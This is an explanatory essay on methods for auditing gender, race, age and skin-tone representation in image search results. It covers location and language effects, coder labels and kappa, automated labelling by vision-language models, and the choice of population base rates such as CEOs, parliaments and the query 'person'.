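In *Location, Location, Location* (2015), Kliman-Silver, Hannák and colleagues tested how far apart two places must be before Google's results differ. They gave the mobile version of Google false GPS coordinates for 59 places, some in voting districts a mile apart and others in different states, and sent every query twice from each place to measure noise. For local queries such as "hospital", 18 to 34% of the results varied with location after subtracting noise, and the differences grew with distance. Results for politicians and controversial topics varied barely more than the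 noise. Results for a job title that is also a local service, such as "dentist", may behave more like those for "hospital".

A browser's apparent location can also be wrong. Hannák and colleagues rented 22 machines from Amazon's data centre in Virginia, and nine received results meant for the United Kingdom, probably because a database had the wrong location for their IP addresses. Kliman-Silver and colleagues guarded against this by checking the location Google printed at the bottom of each page.

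### Pictures of Holocaust victims in 35 locations

The audit in *Invisible in Search?* varied language and location together. The researchers searched Google Images by hand through a VPN, a service that makes a user appear to be somewhere else. They kept only locations where the VPN's address matched the country it claimed, and cleaned the browser after each query. In each place they ran the singular and plural queries, sometimes in another common language as well as the official ones, and saved the top 50 results. This produced 4,381 images from 88 result pages, 87 with 50 images and one with 31.

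Women made up about 40% of the adults, and the share did not reach 50% in any country. The researchers had expected Google's results to emphasise women and children because many memorials and press photographs do. About 14% of the people appeared to be minors. Women and girls were over-represented among people who looked younger than 23 and under-represented among older people. About 76% of the results showed people who seemed to be imprisoned, on their way to a camp, or dead.

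The share of women hardly varied between countries, but other features varied widely. Every image from the Hebrew searches in Israel showed people, compared with fewer than 60% of images in Sweden and Croatia. Neither a country's number of Holocaust memorial sites nor its score for gender equality predicted what its results showed.

The steady share of women makes it unlikely that the result depends on one unusual location. But the same photographs probably appear in many countries, so the 35 locations are not independent. The models also count about 36,000 people rather than 4,381 images, so a photograph of a crowd counts more than a portrait. The researchers did not check who the people were, and some may be guards or politicians at ceremonies, which could lower the share of women.

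The differences between countries are harder to interpret. The paper describes no control pairs, and one person searching by hand cannot search from 35 places at once. Noise seems unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between Israel and Sweden, but it could explain smaller ones. The effects of language and location are also hard to separate in some cases, since the Swedish-language results came only from Sweden. But the researchers searched in German from Austria, Belgium, Germany and Switzerland, so comparing those pages would show the effect of location. Comparing Switzerland's German, French and Italian pages would show the effect of language.

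### How many results to keep

Kay and colleagues labelled 100 images per query, the Holocaust audit used 50, and Gleason and colleagues saved 50 but labelled 15. The number of images labelled can change an audit's conclusion. In an invented example, an image search returns 50 pictures of one person each, in rows of five. The first three rows contain one, two and three women, and the remaining 35 pictures contain 17. The base rate is 40% women. Women make up 40% of the first 15 pictures, which matches the base rate, but 46% of all 50, which exceeds it. If the three rows receive 50%, 30% and 20% of users' attention, the attention-weighted share of women is 34%, which is below the base rate.

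| Method | Women's share | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Top 50, equal weights | 23 ÷ 50 = 46% | +6 points |
| Top 15, equal weights | 6 ÷ 15 = 40% | 0 points |
| Top 15, weighted by attention | 0.5 × 20% + 0.3 × 40% + 0.2 × 60% = 34% | −6 points |

The weighted figure is the best estimate of what users notice if the weights are right. Gleason and colleagues took their weights from a 2014 eye-tracking study of five-column pages. A phone shows fewer columns, so the sixth image may be in the third row instead of the second. Auditors should therefore record the window size and keep a screenshot of each page, as Gleason and colleagues did. If they also publish the unweighted share, readers can apply newer weights.

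A longer list covers more of what the engine offers, but it includes pictures that few people reach. If image results behave as text results did in 2012, personalisation also affects the lower positions most.

Position matters when comparing two lists as well. The Jaccard index treats the first and fiftieth results alike, while a measure called rank-biased overlap gives more weight to the top. If A₁ is the proportion of results that two lists share in their top one, A₂ in their top two and so on, the measure is

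(1 − p) × (A₁ + p × A₂ + p² × A₃ + …)

where p is a number between 0 and 1, and a smaller p puts more weight on the top. *You can't see what you can't see* (2019) cites its use in personalisation research. *Digital Gatekeeping* (2025), an audit of searches about the Israel-Palestine conflict, used it to compare automated browsers in the same and different locations and reported that engines tailored the results.

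### Access in late 2026

Approved researchers can collect results through Google's Search Researcher Result API, an interface that lets a program request data directly. According to Google's *Get started with Search Researcher Result (SRR) API*, a project can send 1,000 requests a day, choose the country and language, and request image results. The API returns the pages a signed-out user would get, though some images may not display. GESIS's *Google Search Data Catalogue* recorded these instructions as unchanged on 17 August 2026. The consumer agency in the earlier example has 778 queries, so sending each one twice would take two days if one request returned enough images.

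Google's pages give different rules for who can apply. *Researcher engagement*, as it stood in August 2026, limits the programme to researchers affiliated with an institution in the EU. *Search Researcher Program*, in an April 2026 version, requires affiliation with a degree-granting institution but has no EU condition. Under the second page's terms, the consumer agency would need a university partner.

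The March 2025 version of Google's acceptable use policy requires researchers to delete the data within two years and forbids them to share it with outsiders. Other teams therefore can't relabel the same images, and an auditor who repeats the study years later may have only the old counts for comparison. The policy also bans reverse engineering, though Google promises that technical limits will never prevent publication of findings and methods. The programme permits limited scraping (collecting pages with a program) of YouTube and Google Shopping, but offers only the API for Search.

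An older way to collect results is Google's Custom Search JSON API, which returns web and image results to paying customers. Google states in *Custom Search JSON API* that the service is closed to new customers and will end on 1 January 2027. In *Evolving Programmable Search Engine*, the company directs users who need the whole web to another product, for which they must register their interest. Hannák and colleagues avoided search APIs because the results sometimes differ from those on the normal results page.

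The Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers request internal data and lets researchers apply directly to a company for publicly accessible data, as explained in *Vetted Researcher Data Access* by Coimisiún na Meán, Ireland's media regulator. The rules for vetted access took effect on 29 October 2025, according to Agence Europe's *DSA* (2025). Google says that vetted researchers should use its secure data room. If regulators start to approve requests, the data could show which experiments had altered a page, something auditors can now only estimate from control pairs.

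## How are the people in the results classified?

Before an auditor can calculate a gap, people called coders, or programs doing the same work, must record who appears in each picture on a saved results page. Coders know only what the picture shows about a person, so they record perceived gender, perceived race or skin tone, and perceived age. If most coders take a woman in a hard hat for a man, the audit counts her as a man.

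An audit of image search should usually record the gender and race that a person appears to have, because other users see the same picture and know no more about the person. This causes trouble mainly in comparisons with a census or labour survey, where people mostly report their own gender and race. Perceived and self-reported labels probably differ more often for race than for gender, for example when someone's parents come from different groups.

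### Which labels to offer

Kay and colleagues asked coders whether each picture showed women, men, children or people of unknown gender, and told them to tick every answer that applied. They offered no non-binary label because their source of base rates, the Bureau of Labor Statistics, counts only women and men. Gleason and colleagues offered four labels: feminine presenting, masculine presenting, non-binary presenting and unsure. The word "presenting" shows that the coder is describing appearance.

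Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, also let coders label a face non-binary, which they did in about 2% of cases. The researchers excluded those labels and collected new ones until three coders had called each face male or female. Dropping 2% of labels hardly changes the share of women, but it removes the people whose appearance fits neither label, so the data can't be used to measure how often Google shows them. An audit could report their share separately, even though no labour survey gives a base rate to compare it with.

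The "unsure" option matters more for the share of women. Without it, coders have to guess, and a coder who guesses from a firefighter's uniform will usually guess that the person is a man.

### Race labels and skin tone

Race labels have the large advantage that censuses use them too, but coders disagree about them. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, had two people label 648 images from a collection of 400 million captioned web pictures, using seven categories of race and ethnicity. Kappa between the two was only 0.654. They often disagreed about who was White, Latino or Middle Eastern, and about who was East Asian or Southeast Asian. These categories depend partly on culture and family history, which a photograph doesn't show.

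Coders can instead match a person's skin to a scale. The older Fitzpatrick scale has six steps, and doctors designed it to describe how skin reacts to sunlight. According to *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, the original work on the scale covered mostly white populations, and people with darker skin find it less inclusive than the alternatives. The ten-step Monk scale covers dark skin in more detail and does not refer to race.

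Lighting can greatly change how light or dark a person's skin looks. Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Skin Tone in the Wild*, point out that a person at step 10 of the Monk scale may look like step 3 in very strong light. They labelled each person once, from several photographs, to find the person's own skin tone. An auditor who wants to know what users see may prefer the tone in the picture the engine shows, and the coders' instructions should specify which to record. A light-to-dark scale also ignores hue. A white office worker and an East Asian one may match the same step, so an audit that recorded only skin tone could miss that a page showed one group and left out the other.

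### Which people in a picture count

Coders asked which person in a picture does the job may rely on the stereotype under study, which is why Kay and colleagues dropped "hairdresser". The same problem arises with doctors and patients, teachers and pupils, and any other job pictured with a client.

Counting everyone in a picture avoids having to decide who the worker is, but it changes what the audit measures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 pictures each show one hairdresser and one client, and that 30 of the hairdressers and 36 of the clients are women. Women are 75% of the hairdressers but 82.5% of the people, so including the clients raises the share of women by 7.5 points. An auditor could ask coders to mark whoever is holding the scissors, without mentioning the job, and have other coders label that person's gender. This should weaken the effect of the stereotype, but only for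 jobs with an obvious tool.

Gleason and colleagues, who were not studying jobs, labelled up to three people in each image. Ulloa and colleagues left out every image with more than one face, which removed 14% of the 30,043 images they retrieved. Guilbeault and colleagues used a program to crop each face so that coders saw only that face and could not choose whom to classify. Cropping also hides uniforms and tools that might influence a coder. Their main result was the same with or without cropping.

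Many results for job titles are drawings, icons or dark silhouettes. They affect the impression a page makes, but an icon of a man in a tie doesn't represent any real manager. The simplest solution is to record whether each picture is a photograph and report the group share with and without the drawings. Requiring a visible face, as Gleason and colleagues did, removes most silhouettes, along with real people facing away from the camera. It also makes the sample depend on the face-detection software. In their comparison, two programs agreed on whether an image contained a face with a kappa of only 0.70.

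Duplicate images are easier to handle. Gleason and colleagues used a program that scores the similarity of two images and treated any pair scoring 0.95 or more as the same picture. Coders then need to label each picture only once. If a picture appears at two positions on the page, the auditor should still count it twice, because users see it twice.

### Kappa, worked through

Kappa compares the agreement that the coders reached with the agreement expected from chance:

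κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In this invented example, the same two coders label 100 portraits for each of two queries.

| | "teacher" | "roofer" |
|---|---|---|
| Both coders choose "woman" | 40 | 2 |
| Both choose "man" | 45 | 83 |
| Only the first chooses "woman" | 10 | 8 |
| Only the second chooses "woman" | 5 | 7 |
| Observed agreement | 85% | 85% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 82.8% |
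| Kappa | 0.70 | 0.13 |

For "teacher", the first coder chose "woman" 50 times and the second 45 times. By chance, they would both choose "woman" in 0.50 × 0.45 of cases and both choose "man" in 0.50 × 0.55, a total of 50%. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50, or 0.70. For "roofer", one coder found ten women on the page and the other nine, but they agreed on only two. Because both chose "man" about nine times in ten, chance alone would produce 82.8% agreement, and the coders barely improved on it.

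A similar case appears in *Depictions of Depression in Generative AI Video Models* (2026), a study of people in AI-made videos. Its coders agreed on age 89% of the time, but kappa was only 0.38 because 88% of the figures looked between 20 and 30. When one group dominates a page, a low kappa may mean that the coders were careless, or only that they had few chances to show they can tell the groups apart. Either way, the auditor can't be confident that the few women on a roofers' page were counted correctly, and they are the people the audit most needs to get right. Kappa averaged over all queries can be high even when it is low on pages like this one.

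### How well people agree

Gleason and colleagues used a version of kappa for more than two coders. For skin tone and age, they weighted each disagreement by the square of its size, so a difference of three steps on the Monk scale counted nine times as much as a difference of one. Kappa for age was between 0.79 and 0.83, almost as high as for gender. Kappa for skin tone was between 0.44 and 0.52, which is low given that small differences counted for little.

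Matias and colleagues report a much higher agreement score, 0.935 on a close relative of kappa, even though their coders chose the same step on the Monk scale only 38.8% of the time and came within one step 88% of the time. The score is high partly because of the people they chose. They tested agreement on 1,000 people, 100 from each of the ten steps, and the score compares the squared distance between coders' labels for the same person with the squared distance between two people drawn at random, which averages 16.5 in such a group. If the 12% of labels that were more than one step apart differed by two steps, the coders' own squared distance averaged about 1, and 1 − 1 ÷ 16.5 is 0.94. If the same coders labeled a results page whose people were spread evenly across steps 1 to 5, the average squared distance between two random people would be 4, and the score would be 0.75.

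Some of the low agreement in Gleason and colleagues' study comes from a lack of variety in the images, which cluster at the light end of the scale, and some is probably real disagreement. Matias and colleagues' coders followed a ten-page protocol and compared each face with reference pictures, while the online workers saw one photograph of each person.

The coders' own characteristics can also affect the labels. In Gleason and colleagues' study, the workers' skin tone correlated with the skin tones they chose for the people in the pictures (r = 0.21). The correlation is weak, accounting for about 4% of the variation in the labels, but it lowered the averages because most of the workers were light-skinned. When the researchers recalculated the results as if workers of every skin tone had taken part equally, Google's average rose from 3.19 to 3.55 and Bing's from 2.99 to 3.41, both still far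 below the middle of the scale. The workers' gender and age had almost no relation to the gender and age labels they chose.

### The majority rule

Kay and colleagues had three coders label each image. They kept the label that at least two coders chose and discarded images without a majority. This removes most random mistakes. If each coder independently mislabeled a hypothetical 10% of images, the majority label would be wrong for only 2.8%.

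When coders share an assumption, however, they tend to make the same mistakes, so the rule offers little protection and high agreement does not show that the labels are right. Kay and colleagues dropped "firefighter" because agreement was only 64%. If a few more coders had assumed that the dark silhouettes were men, agreement would have passed the 80% cut-off and the query would have stayed in the audit, with many more of its images labelled as men.

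Discarding images that coders disagree on can also change a group's measured share, for example if women in helmets confuse coders more often than men in helmets do. Gleason and colleagues instead kept these images and gave each coder's label equal weight, so a person whom two of three coders labeled feminine presenting counted as two thirds of a feminine-presenting person.

### Programs as coders

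Human coding is slow and costs money. Gleason and colleagues paid workers $3.75 to label ten people, one of whom was included to check the worker's attention. At that rate, the consumer agency from the earlier example, with 778 queries and 12 images for each, would pay about $7,800 for two labels per image, even if every image showed only one person.

Feng and Shah (2022), in *Has CEO Gender Bias Really Been Fixed?*, tested whether commercial and open-source software could replace online workers in labelling images. They collected the top 200 Google images for ten occupations, with and without "United States" in the query. Three workers labelled each image, and the researchers compared the share of women in these labels with the results from five programs: Amazon Rekognition, Luxand, Face++, Microsoft Azure and DeepFace. They found only Amazon's acceptable, and only for queries where it detected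 faces in more than half of the images. For those queries, its share of women was within 15% of the workers'. Feng and Shah therefore used Amazon's program for queries with many detectable faces and paid workers to label the rest.

Their test compared totals, so a program that mistook five women for men and five men for women would have scored perfectly. Ulloa and colleagues checked Amazon's program face by face on images from 2021. About 8% of its female labels and 6% of its male labels were wrong, and a research assistant corrected them.

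Auditors can now use vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures. Girrbach and colleagues had three of these models sort pictures of people into "female", "male", "mixed" and "unclear". They then trained a faster program on 100,000 of the results, almost all from pictures that the three models had given the same label, and used it to label nearly 200 million people. The program scored 97.2% on a test set built in the same way, which mostly left out the hard cases. It scored 95% and 90% on two collections that people had labelled.

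People checked 648 of the images and found no case where the program mistook a woman for a man or the reverse. But it sometimes assigned a gender to people whom the human coders had marked as unclear, as with the firefighters, because it relied on clothing when the person was mostly hidden. A program of this kind therefore needs the same "unclear" rule as human coders and a check that it follows the rule. When a person was under 30 pixels wide or high, the program's labels did not reliably agree with human ones.

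For race and ethnicity, agreement between program and human, measured by kappa, was 0.638, almost the same as the 0.654 between the two humans. A program can hardly do better on this measure, because the humans don't always agree on the right answer. Results can look much better when researchers choose easier categories. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026) reports that FairFace, a widely used face program, was accurate on its own test set for 93.7% of white people and 75.4% of everyone else. In *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), the same program reached 95.7%, but that test used AI-made faces and only four categories. The researchers had dropped Latino and Middle Eastern people because they were too easily confused with others. An auditor in the United States who wants to know whether Latino people are missing from the results has to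 keep that category.

Age is harder to classify than gender. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (2026) tested four models, Phi, Qwen, Gemma and Gemini, and all four got gender right for 95 to 99% of people. For people over 70, however, the first three came within five years of the true age only 8 to 32% of the time, and Phi classified more than half of all the people as 18 to 29. If an auditor used Phi to test whether a search engine hides older people, Phi's errors alone would make the engine appear to do so. Specialised face programs do better, but the best of three in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) put only 72% of faces in the correct one of five age bands.

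Some models also refuse to answer. *VISTA* (2026) found that Qwen2-VL refused 50.8% of questions about Asian people in pictures but 35.4% of those about Black people, while four other models answered nearly everything. If a results page showed 100 Asian and 100 Black people and the model refused at those rates, it would label only 49 of the Asian people and 65 of the Black people, so Asian people would make up 43% of those labeled instead of 50%. Some of the questions were open-ended ones about a person's good qualities, so the model might refuse less often when asked only for a label. An auditor should still have people label a sample and count the model's refusals by group.

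Human labels also contain errors. *Which private attributes do VLMs agree on and predict well?* (2026) reports that models sometimes recorded an age group or gender that human annotators had left out, and that disagreements often came from human mistakes. Models also improve quickly, so any figure here may be out of date for the model an auditor uses. The sensible design is to have the model label everything and people label a random sample. The auditor also needs this sample to correct the totals, because even accurate labels can bias later estimates, as *What Does the Model See?* (2026) points out.

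### How the results show people

Image results can match the proportion of women in an occupation and still portray those women as jokes. Kay and colleagues noticed that many of their images of female construction workers were sexualised caricatures of women who almost certainly did not work in construction. A coder who records only gender counts each of them as a woman in construction, which moves the share of women in the results closer to their share of the workforce, or even past it.

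The researchers took the top eight images of women and the top eight of men for each job. They first asked people to describe each person in five adjectives of their own, but this proved too difficult. They then chose eight words, including "professional", "competent", "sexy" and "inappropriate", and at least three people rated how well each word fitted each image on a five-point scale. A statistical model adjusted for differences between individual raters and between male and female raters.

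Raters found people of the gender that dominates a job slightly more professional, competent and trustworthy, and slightly less inappropriate, than people of the other gender. The pictures may really differ, as the construction worker example suggests, or raters may think a woman in a male-dominated job looks less professional whatever the picture shows. Separating these explanations would take pairs of pictures that differ only in the person's gender. The rated qualities seem to matter to users. When participants chose one of eight images to illustrate a job in a presentation, they favoured people rated competent and avoided those rated weird. With the ratings held constant, they still favoured the job's dominant gender.

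Otterbacher and colleagues searched Bing for character traits, which leaves the coder less to judge. The trait is already in the query, so the coder records only the person's gender and doesn't have to decide whether they look warm or competent. This shows which words bring up women but not how the women are portrayed, so Otterbacher and colleagues also examined the portrayals. According to Feng and Shah's summary, people who went against the stereotype, such as competent women, were less likely to appear in a positive light.

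### Faces and bodies

Another measure, the face-to-body ratio, does not rely on opinions. It is the height of the head divided by the height of the visible body. If the head is 180 pixels high in a portrait that shows 240 pixels of the person, the ratio is 0.75. In a full-length photo where the person is also 240 pixels high but the head is only 30, it is 0.125. The psychologist Dane Archer and his colleagues introduced the measure in 1983 and used the word "face-ism" for the tendency to show men's faces and women's bodies. Ulloa and colleagues cite experiments in which people rated the same kind of subject as more intelligent and ambitious when the face filled more of the picture.

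Ulloa and colleagues calculated the ratio from the outlines that Amazon's program draws around faces and bodies, a task on which it made almost no mistakes. The table gives the average ratio for women minus the average for men on each engine in March 2021. A negative number means the pictures showed less face and more body for women than for men. An asterisk marks a difference that is not statistically significant.

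| Engine | "person" | "intelligent person" | "woman" compared with "man" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | −0.06 | −0.20 | −0.03 |
| Bing | −0.03* | −0.04 | −0.08 |
| Baidu | −0.17 | +0.05* | −0.03* |
| Yandex | +0.08 | +0.01* | +0.05 |

The researchers conclude that image search has a face-ism bias, and their figures support this for Google and partly for Bing. Yandex showed less face for men in two of the three comparisons, and Baidu had only one significant difference. The largest figure, for "intelligent person" on Google, comes from a single query that returned mostly men, so a few photographs of women could account for it. The ratio also depends on the subject of a search. Clothes need full-length pictures, so an engine that takes many of its pictures of women from fashion sites will show more of their bodies, however it ranks them.

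### Younger women, older men

Guilbeault and colleagues asked whether online images portray women as younger than they are. They took 3,495 names of occupations and social roles, such as "doctor" and "neighbour", from a dictionary database and collected the top 100 Google images for each from New York in August 2020. Together with gendered searches such as "female doctor" and "male doctor", this produced 657,035 images with faces. The full study covered nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, Flickr, YouTube and the film database IMDb.

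The 6,392 coders sorted the faces from Google and Wikipedia into seven age bands, from 0–11 to 75 and over. The researchers averaged the three coders' answers for each face. Women were rated 0.37 of a band younger than men on Google and 0.71 of a band younger on Wikipedia. These figures don't convert neatly into years because the bands differ in width. The 25–34 band covers ten years and the 35–54 band covers twenty.

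Perceived age may be misleading, because make-up and retouching might make women look younger than they are, or coders might underestimate women's ages. The team tested its coders on faces of known age and found no such bias. It also compared photographs of celebrities with public dates of birth. Women were 6.5 years younger than men on IMDb, 3.3 years younger on Wikipedia and 5.4 years younger in Google images, so errors of perception can't be the whole explanation. These gaps don't show that a search engine prefers younger women, because the film industry may give more work to young actresses than to older ones.

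For ordinary jobs, the researchers compared their images with the US census, which finds no systematic difference in age between working women and men. The census doesn't publish age by gender for single occupations, so they could make the comparison only across five broad industries. In sales, women were older than men in every census year they examined, but Google's pictures showed the men as older. The age gap was also wider in jobs with higher status and pay, though these correlations are very weak (0.08 for status and 0.11 for pay).

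In November 2023, the team had 459 people in the United States estimate the average age of workers in various occupations. Some of them first searched Google Images for a picture of the occupation and uploaded it. Others searched for unrelated things such as apples. Compared with the group that searched for unrelated things, people who had uploaded a picture of a woman estimated an average age 1.75 years lower, and those who had uploaded a picture of a man estimated 0.64 years higher. But the participants chose their own pictures, so someone who already thought of an occupation as young and female might have picked a picture of a young woman. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about the effect of the pictures than one that assigned them at random.

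Gleason and colleagues found a similar pattern in their 2022 labels, using different queries and two search engines. People who looked 10 to 30 were more likely to be feminine presenting, and those who looked 30 to 70 were more likely to be masculine presenting. The lightest skin tones were also more common among feminine-presenting people. The overall share of women was close to the census figure and did not show either pattern. Gleason and colleagues could find these patterns because they had recorded gender, age and skin tone for each person. Kay and colleagues' coders had recorded only who was in each image, so later analysis of those labels could not show that the women were young.

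## Which population should the results be compared with?

A group share of 11% can be far too low or a little too high, depending on the base rate the auditor subtracts from it.

### Women among chief executives

In July 2013, women were 11% of the people in Google's top 100 images for "CEO". Kay and colleagues compared this with official statistics for 2012, in which 27% of US chief executives were women, according to the University of Washington, where two of the researchers worked. The share in the images was 16 percentage points lower.

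The official figure covers the heads of organisations of every size, and most organisations are small. Chief executives in the newspapers tend to run very large ones, where women were much rarer. Fairchild (2014), in *Number of Fortune 500 women CEOs reaches historic high*, counted 24 women leading companies in the Fortune 500, a yearly ranking of the biggest US companies, up from 20 (4%) a year before. Other figures from the time are similar. Sellers (2012), in *Slow progress for women leaders in corporate America*, expected 21 on 1 January 2013, and Pew Research Center (2013) put women's share of the top jobs at the largest US corporations below 5% that December. Google's page overrepresented women compared with these companies.

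The table adds two broader standards, an equal split and the figure for all employed people in 2012. The second comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed persons by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity*.

| Standard | Women's base rate | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 50% | −39 points | 0.22 |
| All employed people in the US, 2012 | 47% | −36 points | 0.23 |
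| US chief executives, 2012 | 27% | −16 points | 0.41 |
| Heads of Fortune 500 companies, 2013 | 4% | +7 points | 2.75 |

All four base rates are correct, so better data will not settle which one to use. Different parts of the same page can also match different rates. Suppose that 70 of the 100 people on a page ran Fortune 500 companies and the other 30 were typical of US chief executives as a whole. If 4% of the first group and 27% of the second were women, the page would show about 11 women (2.8 + 8.1). The real page might have had this mix, but nobody can tell from the labels, because the coders recorded each person's gender and not their employer.

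However, the Fortune 500 figure is a good standard only for the image results that come from news sites. *Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024) found that the most common source of Google's images in 2020 was personal blogs, followed by business, news and stock photo sites. A stock photo of a "CEO" usually shows a model, who belongs to neither population.

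All these figures belong to 2012 and 2013, and Feng and Shah have since tested whether Google fixed the result.

### Seven candidates

| Base rate | Argument for it |
|---|---|
| Equal split | The query names no group, so no group should have an advantage |
| National workforce | Official surveys count it occupation by occupation |
| The world's workers | The web is international, and so are its pictures |
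| Users of the engine | A service should show its users people like themselves |
| Public opinion | Users judge a page by what they expect to see |
| Text about the same subject | It comes from the same web, so a difference points to something about pictures |
| People who are photographed | An engine can only show people whom somebody photographed |

An equal split is simplest for gender, and for a query like "person" it nearly matches the population too. It makes much less sense for race. In the census figures that Gleason and colleagues use, 58.9% of Americans are white, 19.1% Hispanic, 13.6% Black, 6.3% Asian and 1.3% Native American. Equal shares for these five groups would put Native Americans at 20%, about 15 times their share of the population. If results matched the census instead, only about one in five pages showing 15 people would include a Native American person. One page therefore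 can't show whether results match the census, so the auditor has to combine many pages.

The national workforce is a good comparison if a job title covers the same kind of people in the survey and in the search results. In 2013, women were 25% of the people in Google's images for "author" and 56% of working US authors. Many of the images presumably show famous authors, including dead ones, whom no labour survey counts. An auditor could separate the living authors from the dead ones before attributing the whole 31-point gap to bias.

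A worldwide figure for the workers in a profession is attractive in principle but hard to obtain, because countries classify jobs differently and many count them poorly. It could also be wrong for individual countries, since a world average of 50% women would not describe a country where the profession is mostly female or one where it is mostly male.

Comparing results with the engine's users makes the standard depend on how well the engine already serves people. If its results discourage some group from using it, that group's share of users falls, and the engine can then meet the standard by showing fewer people from that group. Users' demographics are also hard to measure from outside. The people who supplied Gleason and colleagues' queries were whiter and older than the public, which reflects who agreed to install a browser extension as well as who searches.

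Public opinion about who works in an occupation is fairly accurate. When Kay and colleagues asked people what percentage of workers in various US occupations were women, the official figures accounted for about 72% of the variation in the answers. But if image results influence opinion, an engine that has misled people for years will look accurate when an auditor compares its results with what those people believe.

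Guilbeault points out in Stanford University's account of his work that a writer can leave gender out. "The doctor administered the test" could describe anyone, but viewers of a photograph of the same event would almost always see a man or a woman. News text may therefore look balanced simply because it omits gender.

Search results can be compared with the people who are photographed, since they are the closest match to the material available to an engine. This comparison doesn't count imbalances created by photographers and editors against the engine, so it is useful for judging whether the engine is at fault but not for judging what users see. A narrower comparison, with the matching items in the engine's index, would isolate the effect of ranking.

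### Accurate pictures or equal ones

The choice of population figures depends on whether a search engine is meant to describe the world as it is or to avoid reinforcing its inequalities.

The case for accuracy is that people use search engines to find things out. If few women work in a profession, a page that showed equal numbers of men and women would hide a problem that a student might want to know about before choosing a career. Accuracy is also easier to check, because two auditors with different politics can agree on a labour statistic. It also requires a smaller change. Kay and colleagues thought that matching the results to the workforce would take only slight adjustments and would hardly affect users' opinions of the results' quality.

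The argument for comparing results with equal representation is that people look at a page of portraits for examples of who does a job, not for labour statistics. A girl who sees 11 women among 100 chief executives may conclude that the job isn't for her. An accurate page also shows the outcome of past discrimination to everyone who searches. If that discourages some of them from entering the profession, the imbalance will persist and accurate results will continue to reflect it.

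Kay and colleagues describe both options and decline to choose between them. They add a third, exaggerating the stereotype, which no auditor would recommend. In one of their experiments, participants rated how well pages of eight images, with the gender mix altered, matched a search for an occupation. They gave higher ratings to pages with more men for male-dominated jobs and more women for female-dominated jobs. A company that tuned its results to such ratings could unintentionally make its pages more stereotyped than the workforce, so user satisfaction is a poor guide to whether a gap is acceptable.

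Rohrbach, Makhortykh and Sydorova (2026), in *The Prevalence and Consequences of Women's Algorithmic Underrepresentation*, face the same choice in politics and lean towards correction where representation matters most to public life. They concede that equal representation is hard to achieve, since a search engine would have to balance gender, race, ethnicity and religion at once. I would add that someone would also have to decide which searches count as important.

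### One set of images, four standards

Most audits use one base rate. Guilbeault and colleagues compared the same images with several, which shows how much the choice matters. They collected over a million images from Wikipedia, IMDb and the August 2020 Google results for 3,495 occupations and social roles. They repeated the Google searches from Amsterdam, Bangalore, Frankfurt, Singapore and Toronto and got similar results.

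They scored each category from −1 (all women) to 1 (all men), with 0 for an even split. For a score *s*, the share of women is (1 − *s*) ÷ 2, so 0.15 means 42.5% women.

To score text on the same scale, the researchers used a program trained on more than 100 billion words of Google News, which represents words as points in space and places those used in similar contexts close together. They measured whether a category such as "banker" lay closer to "man", "his" and "he" or to "woman", "her" and "she", then rescaled the results so that the most feminine category scored −1 and the most masculine 1. To measure public opinion, they asked 2,500 people which gender they most expected to belong to each category, with 20 people answering per category. For the workforce, they matched 685 occupations with 2019 US labour statistics.

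| Standard | Average score of the standard | Average score of the images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| News text | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| US workforce (685 occupations) | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Public opinion | 0.115 | 0.14 | 0.025 |

The images showed too many men by every standard, but the excess was more than five times as large when compared with an equal split as when compared with public opinion. Compared with the workforce, the difference of 0.07 means that women were about 42.5% of the faces and 46% of the workers. That 3.5-point shortfall is real but modest, and much smaller than the gap for "CEO" alone.

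The comparison with text is the least certain. A text score of 0 marks a position between two clusters of words, so a score of 0 for bankers doesn't mean that half the bankers in the news are women. The researchers tried other ways of scaling the scores and other collections of text, including news from 2021 to 2023, and still found more bias in images than in text. But the news text was inaccurate, since its average score of 0 across the 685 occupations was less male than the workforce.

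Averages also hide errors in opposite directions. The images associated jobs with a gender more strongly than text did, in both mostly female and mostly male categories.

### "Person" in 52 countries

For the query "person", nearly everyone would accept about half women as the standard, because women make up about half the population of almost every country. The Google results that Vlasceanu and Amodio recorded in November 2021 were often far from that. Men made up about 90% of the results in Hungary and Turkey but only 30% in Belgium.

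The researchers compared the share of men in each country's search results with the country's score on the Global Gender Gap Index, a World Economic Forum index that combines measures of women's position in work, education, health and politics. Results for less equal countries showed more men, with a correlation of 0.47 in the first round of searches and 0.50 in the second. The correlation remained after the researchers adjusted for the percentage of women in each population.

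A correlation of 0.50 means that national inequality accounts for about a quarter of the variation in results between countries. The true figure could be higher, since the results for a single word fluctuate randomly, which tends to weaken the correlation. The cause of the pattern is less clear. Less equal countries also differ from more equal ones in wealth and in the number of photographs on their websites, and either might affect the results. Countries that share a language also share web pages, so the 52 countries provide fewer than 52 independent tests.

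Vlasceanu and Amodio conclude that the search engine reflects the inequality of the society around it. This doesn't justify the Turkish results, even for someone who wants search results to mirror society. The query was "person", and women make up about half the population in Turkey, as they do in Finland. Results that show 90% men therefore misrepresent the population, even if they accurately reflect whom local websites tend to present as typical.

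### Where the true share is known exactly

Parliaments publish lists of their members, so an auditor can find the share of women without a survey. Rohrbach and colleagues relied on this in August 2023 when they audited Google image results for 84 legislative chambers in 56 countries. They searched for each chamber's name in the country's main language and added the local word for "person" to get fewer pictures of buildings. They kept the first 75 images for each chamber and used Amazon's face analysis program to label the gender of the 58,343 people shown. On a sample of 300, the program's labels agreed closely with their own.

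Women averaged 29.2% of the people in Google's images of lower or single chambers and 28.1% in its images of upper chambers. The researchers compare these figures with the similar share of women in the world's parliaments, 26.7%, and conclude that Google on average accurately mirrors who sits in parliament. Both figures are more than 20 points below an equal split.

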